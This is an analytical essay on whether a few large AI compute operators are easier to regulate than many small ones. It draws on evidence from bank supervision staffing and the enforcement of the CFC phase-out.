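# Why a few large compute operators are easier to regulate than many small ones

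## Who runs frontier compute and what a regulator would ask of them

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that companies need to train the most capable AI models, or to run them for very large numbers of users. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together hold roughly seven-tenths of the world's AI chip capacity. Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI start from this concentration, because a government that wants to know who is training a powerful model, or to stop them, would have only a few companies to contact. How well this would work depends on who actually runs the chips and what a regulator would want from them.

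### Owner, operator, tenant and developer

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Network cabling lets thousands of chips work on a single job, and the site needs cooling and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had access to 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies use these sites for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer users.

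One site can involve several companies. The owner has title to the chips. The operator runs the data centre from day to day, for its own use or for rent. The tenant pays for capacity, and the developer uses it to build AI models. Google can fill all four roles at once. An investment fund could instead buy the chips and lease them to a cloud start-up. The start-up would run them and rent the whole hall to a larger cloud company, whose customer would train a model there. The land may belong to yet another company or person. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, a former crypto-mining company, is developing the site. Lambda, backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, is the cloud provider, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the customer.

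Companies also switch between using their own compute, renting it out and renting it from others. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran its own models at its Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit analysts use to compare chips with Nvidia's H100. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and since late 2025 has signed large deals to rent more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has so far rented almost all its compute but plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

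A rule has to specify which role it binds, because operators, developers and owners know and control different things. The operator can read the meters and cut the power, while the developer knows what the model is and what it can do. A fund that only owns the chips may know neither how much power they use nor what model they run, and may have nobody on site. The roles of operator and developer can also be hard to separate. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips.

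### Who holds the chips now

"Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for the largest data-centre companies, and here it means the five American ones above. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counted Apple and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Britain's Nscale, is a newer, smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) points out that every hyperscaler except Meta also rents out some of its chips, so renting alone does not separate the two groups.

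Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so any ownership figure is an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. This is its latest figure because it left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final.

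The calculation starts from the sales of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using the work of financial and industry analysts. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta in early 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch then checks these shares against each company's reported spending on equipment and buildings, and runs the model many times with varied inputs to get a range. It credits Google and Amazon with all of the chips they design for themselves.

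Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, though they buy only a little over half of Nvidia's output. This is partly because Google also uses its own chips, called TPUs. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and TPUs account for almost 4 million of that.

The estimate is least reliable for smaller operators. Evidence on Oracle is thin, and Epoch groups all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Most of the rest, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, is in a category that includes most of the smaller operators and for which Epoch has no full breakdown. Converting capacity into H100-equivalents adds further error because it relies on each chip's top rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and real performance varies with the job.

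Companies that own AI chips do not necessarily use them for frontier AI. Epoch's median estimates of the compute each developer was using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. Together these five probably used less than half of the AI compute operating at the time. Much of the rest goes to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, or to smaller developers' models. A regulator interested in the frontier therefore has few developers to oversee as well as few owners, and Google and Meta belong to both groups. The five developers' share may well grow, since OpenAI's computing power was roughly quadrupling each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in that year.

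### Where the new chips are going

Ownership at the end of 2025 doesn't reflect later purchases, and the pattern of buying has since changed. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. secwatch.observer's summary of the company's securities filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), splits that into $60.1 billion from "Hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion (44%) from everyone else. The earlier rows below come from Nvidia's own published series.

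| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($bn) | All other buyers ($bn) | Share of other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Other buyers' share fell by 20 percentage points between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, which fits Epoch's finding that the hyperscalers' holdings grew over the same period. It then recovered most of that loss, almost entirely after Epoch's last data point, so the 71% figure may already be too high.

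It is hard to say by how much, because Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category is broader than Epoch's list of five. Nvidia (2026) defines it as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put the top five customers at a little over 50% of data-centre revenue, while "Hyperscale" accounts for 68% in the revised series. Nvidia has also moved one unnamed company into the category because that company's business model changed. The share of sales going to firms outside the five is therefore probably above 44%. But not all of those firms are neoclouds. Kress's description of the non-hyperscale group, quoted in Fortune (2026), also includes governments' national projects and ordinary enterprises.

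However, hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of chips, because they pay somewhat less per chip than the average customer and because Nvidia's accounts leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

Ownership of compute can shift quickly when the stock grows this fast. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of it will be less than a year old at the end of the year. If the five hyperscalers took 60% of that new capacity, a figure chosen only for illustration, their share of the total would fall from 71% to about 64%, close to where it stood at the start of 2024.

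Anthropic's contracts show who some of the new operators are. In August 2026 it agreed to spend $45 billion over six years at Nscale's campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, 2026). Earlier that month it signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a company that had just launched (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). Including the Lambda deal in Texas, its contracts with these three neoclouds total about $90 billion.

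The hyperscalers still hold larger and firmer commitments than the neoclouds. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Some of the neocloud deals may fall through. The analyst Nick Patience noted in November that Anthropic may terminate its contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found. Neoclouds mostly build with borrowed money, and Nvidia, which has supported many of them, is becoming more selective. It has $32 billion of lease commitments directly with neoclouds, which are also its customers, but *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that it now expects them to bring their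 own capital.

The market is still concentrated in a few large operators, and the smaller ones have grown fast over the past year on uncertain finances. SpaceX fits neither group. It is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, but either company can end their agreements on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

### Four jobs for an operator

Heim and Fist's 2024 paper gave the fullest early explanation of why a regulator would go to compute operators when developers make the models. Governments were then relying largely on AI companies to report on themselves, and the companies had growing reasons to distort what they reported. Operators stand between the developer and the hardware, and they already hold much of the relevant information. The paper, which calls them compute providers, proposed that they take on four tasks.

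- Securing: an operator would help protect the systems on its premises, for example by keeping thieves from copying a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Keeping records: it would log how much compute each customer uses, so that officials who suspect a developer of training a very large model without reporting it have something to consult.
- Verifying: it would check a customer's statements for itself, for example by confirming that a developer whose training run passed a legal threshold had filed the required report.
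- Enforcing: it would refuse to rent chips to a developer that lacks a licence the law requires.

Other industries work this way. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and turn some people away at the gate.

The paper's case study was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Under it, the US government had begun requiring operators to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The paper proposed extending the record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier, then adding verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the government returned to foreigners' remote access to chips with a rule in November 2026.

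A compute operator has billing data and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues judged that this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to add up the compute a job has used. It is not enough to establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check those, the operator would need either access to the customer's code and data or further advances in "confidential computing", hardware techniques that would let the customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest.

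The scheme suits a case like Anthropic renting from Amazon, where one company keeps records on another. It suits Google, the largest owner of AI compute, less well. Heim and colleagues wanted to cover in-house use too, so that no developer could escape the scheme by calling its use internal. But when Google keeps records on Google DeepMind, Google is still reporting on itself, so it is one of the operators least useful as the independent check the proposal was meant to provide.

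### What "easier to regulate" means

If operators are to do any of these jobs, someone has to regulate them, and how hard that is depends partly on how many there are. "Easier to regulate" can mean four things, which people often conflate.

Regulating a compute operator requires four things. First, the regulator must know the firm exists. This is easy with Microsoft but harder with a firm like Volta, which was about a week old when it signed a $10 billion contract. Second, officials must be able to get into the firm's sites and records and understand what they find there. Third, the firm must follow the rule even when no inspector is present. Fourth, the regulator must be able to penalize violations heavily enough to matter to the firm.

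A company can be easy to regulate in one of these senses and hard in another. A regulator can easily find Google, but would need to do a lot of work to examine its fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents, which serves a search engine, a cloud business and an AI laboratory. A neocloud with one site and one tenant might take only an afternoon to examine, but it could be harder to find and might run out of money before a fine is due.

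The number of operators affects how well a government can enforce a rule, but not whether the rule is worth having. A government could identify, examine, direct and punish every operator in the country and still be enforcing a reporting threshold that misses the dangerous models.

The claim is that, for the same amount of compute and the same rules, a concentrated market, in which a few firms hold most of the capacity, is easier to regulate than a fragmented one. Its supporters usually give five reasons. A regulator's limited staff can cover a few firms more closely than many. A few large operators are easy to find. Large firms can bear compliance costs that would sink small ones. They also have more to lose from penalties and bad publicity. Finally, they are within a government's reach because they sell to it and their data centres cannot move. The main counterargument is that size also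 gives a firm power over its regulator.

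## How many firms a regulator's staff can supervise

A regulator has a fixed number of staff in any one year, so the more time its officials spend at one firm, the less they have for others. If supervising a firm twice as large takes less than twice the work, the same stock of chips needs fewer officials when fewer companies run it. If it takes exactly twice the work, the number of companies makes no difference.

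No regulator yet examines compute operators routinely enough to measure how many its staff can supervise, so the best evidence comes from banking, where American examiners record the hours they spend on each bank. Supervision here means the continuing examination of a firm, as distinct from writing the rules it must follow. Examiners meet a bank's managers, read its internal reports, judge whether it understands its risks and tell it to fix any problems they find. An official checking a cloud company's records of its customers' compute use would do similar work.

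### A model of examiners' time

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, modelled how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides its examiners among banks. Each of its twelve districts has its own examiners, who supervise the banks based there. In the model, a district starts the year with a fixed number of examiner hours and has to divide them among banks that differ in size and riskiness.

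Supervision lowers a bank's risk, but an hour goes less far at a larger bank, which has more loans and more lines of business to look at. The economists therefore define the intensity of supervision, s, as

s = log H − α log A

where H is the number of hours examiners spend on the bank in a year and A is the value of its assets. The bank falls into distress the following year if its own riskiness, minus γ times s, plus a random shock, is greater than zero. So γ measures how well supervision works, and α measures how quickly the work grows with size. Rearranging gives the hours needed to keep a bank of a given riskiness at a given chance of distress:

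H = k × A^α

Here k depends on how risky the bank is and how safe the supervisor wants it to be. If α is 1, a bank twice the size takes twice as many hours to supervise. If α is below 1, supervision has economies of scale.

The district then divides hours among its banks to minimize the sum of their chances of distress, weighted by how much the supervisor cares about each bank. At the best division, one more hour would reduce that weighted sum by the same amount at any bank. When one bank gets into trouble, the others in its district lose hours.

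γ and α are hard to estimate from real data because examiners spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a simple comparison of hours and later distress shows no benefit from supervision. To avoid this problem, Eisenbach and colleagues used three situations in which a bank's hours changed for reasons unrelated to its own condition. Problems at other banks in the district pulled examiners away. The largest banks in a district got extra attention simply because they were the largest there. Small, healthy banks needed an examination only every second year, so their hours dropped in the years between.

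The data cover about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014. Records for all twelve Federal Reserve districts begin only in 2006. Examiners spent an average of about 6,900 hours a year on each company with at least $10 billion in assets, the work of three or four full-time examiners. They spent about 310 hours a year on each smaller company, or two months of one examiner's time.

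Doubling the supervisory hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. "Severe stress" means that the bank failed or received one of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale. For banks that already had the worst ratings, the reduction was about 8 points. Failures were rare in the sample, and the estimate for failure alone is too large to take literally, because it implies a reduction of about 1 point when the average chance of failure is only half a point.

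The estimate of α is 0.52 when the measure of distress is severe stress, 0.60 when it is failure and 0.76 when it is very low profit. Only the first two are clearly below 1 by the usual statistical tests. The economists summarize the exponent as about 0.6, so a bank 10% larger needs about 6% more hours for the same result.

### Splitting the same capacity among more firms

The formula also gives the increase in supervisory hours when more firms hold the same total assets. Supervising one firm with assets A takes k × A^α hours. If n equal firms share those assets, supervising them all takes n × k × (A/n)^α hours, which is n^(1−α) times as many. With an exponent of 0.6 and 100 firms in place of one, the multiplier is 100^0.4, or about 6.3. It is the same if 500 equal firms replace five equal firms. The table shows how the multiplier varies with the exponent.

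| Firms replacing each original firm | Exponent 0.52 | Exponent 0.60 | Exponent 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

A regulator facing 100 times as many firms would need several times as many staff, but not 100 times as many, because each firm would be small and need little attention.

If the staff did not grow, risk would rise. Suppose a bank with the average 5.3% chance of severe stress were split into 100 equal banks, with its examiners' hours divided equally among them. The estimates imply that each new bank would have about a 14% chance of severe stress.

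These numbers are only an illustration when applied to compute, partly because the exponent combines two effects. Examiners may be more efficient at large banks, but large banks may also be safer, for example because they lend to many kinds of borrower. Eisenbach and colleagues can't separate the two. A large fleet of AI chips has no comparable protection against an unreported training run. If large banks' built-in safety explains much of the saving in supervision, the exponent for compute would be closer to 1, and fragmentation would add less supervisory work than the table suggests.

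The work of supervising a firm may also depend more on how many customers it has than on its size. If a data centre rents its whole capacity to one AI developer, the regulator has only one customer's records to check, however many chips the data centre has. A cloud company of the same size might have thousands of customers, and so far more records. Splitting a big cloud company into 100 operators might add little work if each had a single customer, but a lot if each had a long customer list.

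Other differences would make fragmentation take up more staff time. American banks need a charter to operate, so the Federal Reserve already knew about every firm in the sample. The study also left out banks with less than $1 billion in assets, because examiners often logged their time on those under a general heading. It therefore can't show how much staff time it takes to find firms or to supervise very small ones.

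### Where the hours go in practice

A bank 10% larger gets almost 10% more hours from examiners, so timesheets alone don't show these economies of scale. Eisenbach and colleagues attribute this to supervisors' priorities. A large bank takes less work for its size, but supervisors care much more about its failure, which could damage other banks and the wider economy. In their estimates, the weight supervisors put on a bank's distress grows with its size, with an exponent between 1.0 and 1.4. The exponent for actual hours falls between this one and the lower one for the work itself, because both affect how supervisors allocate their time.

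The Federal Reserve has used the staff time saved by concentration to watch large banks more closely, and a regulator of compute might do the same with Google or Microsoft. Concentration would then improve supervision without reducing the number of staff.

The gap between hours and estimates also shows how much the 0.6 depends on the model. An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), found that hours rose less than proportionally with size and concluded that breaking up large banks would raise the total cost of supervision. The later paper supports the same conclusion, but it found that hours rise about in proportion to size, so its evidence is an estimate of how many hours a bank would need if supervisors cared about every dollar of assets equally, which nobody has observed directly.

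After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half and shifted its attention towards large banks. Allowing for size and risk, supervisory hours rose by roughly 90% at banks with $10 billion or more in assets and fell by over 20% at smaller ones. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that this shift lowered large banks' yearly chance of severe stress by 0.12 percentage points, but raised small banks' chance by 1.1 points and the average across all banks by 0.88 points.

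That average counts a $2 billion bank the same as a $2 trillion one. When banks are weighted by assets, the net increase is only 0.02 points. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on whether many small failures are as bad as one large one. For compute, the answer depends on the type of harm. Stolen model weights, for example, can do the same damage whether they came from a large operator or a small one.

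The Federal Reserve was also slow to hire. The crisis made banks riskier and brought new ones, such as Goldman Sachs, under its supervision, and staffing did not catch up until 2014. If the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower over the period. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone, so a compute regulator that took seven years to adjust would fall far behind.

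### Evidence from the largest bank in each district

Empirical research also supports closer supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compared banks that ranked among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. A mid-sized bank could be one of the largest in a district with few big banks but rank far lower in New York.

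Supervisors give the top banks more attention. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, estimated that they spend 15 to 50% more hours on the five largest banks in a district, and Eisenbach and colleagues later estimated 86% more. Hirtle and colleagues found that the top banks' share of loans in or near default was 15 to 25% lower than at the matched banks. The top banks' earnings were also steadier, and the difference in risk was greater in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

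A 20% increase in examiners' hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The top banks could have differed in some other way, such as facing less local competition, or some districts could have had better examiners. But if the extra hours caused the fall, they make a difference even at fairly large firms, and a regulator with few firms can give each of them more hours.

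### Sharing the work between central and national supervisors

A regulator responsible for many firms can also supervise only the large ones itself and leave the rest to other authorities. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises 112 banking groups, according to its *List of supervised banks*. The ECB counted 820 separate entities in these groups after its 2025 review. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks day to day, within a framework that the ECB sets and monitors.

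The main test is a size threshold. The ECB normally supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some smaller ones, for example because they are among the largest in their country. The 112 groups it supervises hold about four-fifths of the area's banking assets, so the ECB can cover most of the system and still assign a dedicated team to each group.

This arrangement moves the work on small banks to national authorities, whose examiners still have to understand about 2,000 managements and sets of accounts. The ECB also has to check that the 20 or so national authorities are doing this to a similar standard. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) compares central and national supervision. A central supervisor can compare banks across the area, benefits from economies of scale and tends to be less lenient. It also makes it harder for banks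 to choose a lenient supervisor. National officials know their own markets better, and the ECB depends on their expertise.

They also noted that banks may act strategically around the threshold, and suggested that the ECB consider a bank's business model as well as its size. The same would apply to compute, where an operator whose only tenant is a frontier AI developer may deserve central supervision even if it is small compared with the hyperscalers.

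### Canada's few banks and America's many

Canada and the United States are the standard comparison between a concentrated banking system and a fragmented one. Canada's six largest banks hold about nine-tenths of its banking assets, and one federal agency supervises them. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, and several federal agencies and the states supervise them. About 9,000 American banks failed in the early 1930s, while no Canadian bank failed during the Depression. No Canadian bank failed in 2008 either, or needed the government to buy its shares.

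*Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008?* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2015) traces the difference to nineteenth-century choices. Canada put banking under its federal government and let banks open branches nationwide, which produced a few large banks. American states chartered their own banks and mostly kept out banks from other states, which produced thousands of small ones. Securities markets and investment banks developed to do what these small banks could not.

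By 2008 Canada's banks had taken over most of the country's mortgage lending and investment banking, so its single supervisor could see the main sources of risk. In the United States much of that risk was in investment banks and money market funds, outside the reach of bank supervisors, and several agencies competed to oversee the rest. On this account, the fact that Canada's risky activity happened inside its banks mattered at least as much as the small number of banks.

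Some other explanations for Canadian banks' resilience don't depend on supervision. Canadian banks with branches in every province could offset losses in one region with profits in another, while a one-town bank in Kansas depended on the local harvest. Canadian lenders also made far fewer subprime mortgages before 2008, and borrowers with small down payments had to take out mortgage insurance. *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (Ratnovski and Huang, 2009), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compared large banks across rich countries and found that Canadian banks stood out mainly for relying on ordinary deposits, which are less likely to be withdrawn in a panic than loans from other financial firms.

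Government help may also explain part of the record. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993) argued in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922–1940* that most of Canada's large banks were insolvent at market prices in the 1930s and survived because people expected the government to back them. In 2008 the government bought tens of billions of dollars of insured mortgages from the banks to keep them supplied with cash. A country with six big banks has strong reasons to rescue any of them, so an absence of failures doesn't prove that supervision worked.

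Canada's record is thus weak evidence that fewer firms make supervision more effective, because the two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from examiners having fewer firms to supervise.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Having enough examiners to find a problem doesn't guarantee that the firm will fix it. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were asking for about $100 billion more on March 10, the day the bank failed.

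A bank failure alone is poor evidence about the quality of supervision because, as Eisenbach and colleagues noted in 2016, a careful bank with good supervisors can still be unlucky. In this case, though, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led in April 2023 by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found that examiners had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and in 2022 its supervisors had rated its governance and controls deficient.

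Barr's review concluded that supervisors had not understood how serious the bank's problems were as it grew, and had not made it fix them quickly enough. It also blamed weaker rules for banks of that size and a policy change that led supervisors to seek more evidence before acting. More hours would probably have helped supervisors understand the problems, but would have helped less with the other failings. The review also noted a shortage of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by about 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

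Growth made the bank even harder to supervise. Its assets tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and in 2021 it moved from the team for regional banks to the one for large banks. The new team applied tougher standards but needed time to get to know the bank. Neoclouds can grow faster than this. A regulator that assigned staff according to last year's size would have had nobody assigned to Volta when it signed its contract with Anthropic.

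### The staff overseeing compute today

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, does more than any other US agency to control AI chips. It enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies can go to which countries. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau had funding for 585 posts in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 403 in 2013, but no long-term plan for its workforce.

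The bureau's enforcement unit has 299 posts. Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Only 25 enforcement officials work overseas, where smugglers divert many of the chips. The administration has asked to expand the unit to 669 posts in the 2027 fiscal year, including 65 overseas, and to raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million.

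Congress doesn't always grant such requests in full. For 2026 the president asked for $303 million for the whole bureau (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025), and Congress provided $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026).

These people also work on cases outside AI chips, recently including chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. Their work on compute grew on November 19, 2026, when companies began to need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to firms with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. To enforce this, the bureau has to know who a data centre's customers are as well as where the chips went.

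The European Union's AI Office is smaller. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

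The group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU AI Office alone enforces the EU's rules on these models, which can do many different tasks. But those rules apply to developers and not to companies that only run data centres, so the office's staff don't examine compute operators as such.

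Suppose the American bureau assigned a tenth of its 299 enforcement posts, about 30 people, to supervising compute operators. This is generous, since most of its staff investigate violations rather than carry out routine examinations. At 1,900 hours a year each, they would have about 57,000 hours. Five equal operators would get 11,400 hours apiece, well above the average for a large American bank in the Federal Reserve data. If 500 equal operators ran the same chips, each would get 114 hours, about a third of what a small bank received. If the exponent of 0.6 held for compute, supervising the 500 to the same standard as the five would take about 190 people, nearly two-thirds of the bureau's enforcement staff.

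## Finding every operator

The 190 officials in that example would need a list of the 500 operators before they could start. A data centre in the United States needs building and environmental permits, but its owner does not need a licence to run AI chips the way a bank needs a charter to operate, so a regulator would have to draw up the list itself.

Finding every operator is easy in a concentrated market. The five hyperscalers are all listed on stock exchanges and report their spending every quarter, and a rival would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to join them. A list of 500 firms goes out of date faster. If a tenth of them opened, closed or merged each year, the regulator would have 50 corrections to make, and it would learn of some changes late. It cannot examine an operator it doesn't know about, however many examiners it employs.

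The chemical industry is a test of how much this matters, because governments have tried to control the same substances both at a few large producers and at scattered small ones.

### The few companies that made CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where their chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Two chemists proposed this mechanism in 1974.

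DuPont, the American chemical company that sold CFCs as Freon, then had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, counted fewer than half a dozen major producers. A broader count includes the thirteen producers from around the world that, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, founded the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes in 1987 and 1988. Far more companies used CFCs, from refrigeration repair shops to large electronics manufacturers, and Falkner found them too diverse to coordinate their response.

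In September 1987, 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). The treaty limited each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A government could therefore check compliance using customs records and the output of a few factories, without visiting every business that owned a refrigerator. The large producers had already set up a system for reporting their output. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, or by 2010 in developing countries.

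DuPont opposed regulation for more than a decade. It promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but it helped organize an industry alliance against new American rules. By its own account, it held in the late 1970s and early 1980s that further regulation should wait for the science. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year DuPont supported an international limit, and in March 1988, within a week of a report of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

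DuPont said that science had driven the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. Customers would pay that much only if governments restricted the cheaper product. The substitutes eventually made more money than Freon, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007). Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the new markets.

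The short list of major producers made the phase-out rule simple to enforce once the largest producer had a reason to support it. The list didn't bring about the phase-out by itself, since regulators could have named every major producer in 1975.

### The return of CFC-11

One of these chemicals, CFC-11, makes polyurethane foam expand. Countries reported almost no production of it after 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leak should shrink as the stock runs down, and the amount in the air should fall faster each year.

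The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 metric tons (give or take 5,000).

The decline could also have slowed because the upper atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, so the scientists looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Simulations showed that changes in atmospheric circulation might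 explain no more than half of the estimated increase. Faster leakage from old foam was also an unlikely cause, because the share of the stock escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China. They estimated that the region's yearly emissions were about 7,000 tons higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. That was 40 to 60% of the global rise, and it came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as Caixin's *In Depth* (2019) reported.

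Reporters and campaigners had already found people who were using CFC-11. The New York Times visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment (*In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, 2018). The owner of one refrigerator factory there said nobody had come to check which foaming agent he used. A refrigeration expert in the province had told officials that many plants making CFC-11 had no commercial registration or even a name, and that some moved regularly.

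The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and their suppliers through online trading sites. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) described its use as common across the industry. China Daily reported that China's environment ministry then searched 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at only 10.

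The two surveys give rates of 86% and 0.9%, and neither is a good estimate for the whole industry. The EIA's sample was small and not random. The ministry's inspectors arrived after months of publicity, and staff at one Hebei factory had told the EIA that workers hid the materials when they heard an inspection was coming.

Inspectors had even less success finding the producers. In the same campaign, the ministry destroyed two production sites and seized 29.9 tons of CFC-11 according to China Daily, or 129.9 tons according to Caixin. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that unreported production worldwide averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tons a year between 2013 and 2018.

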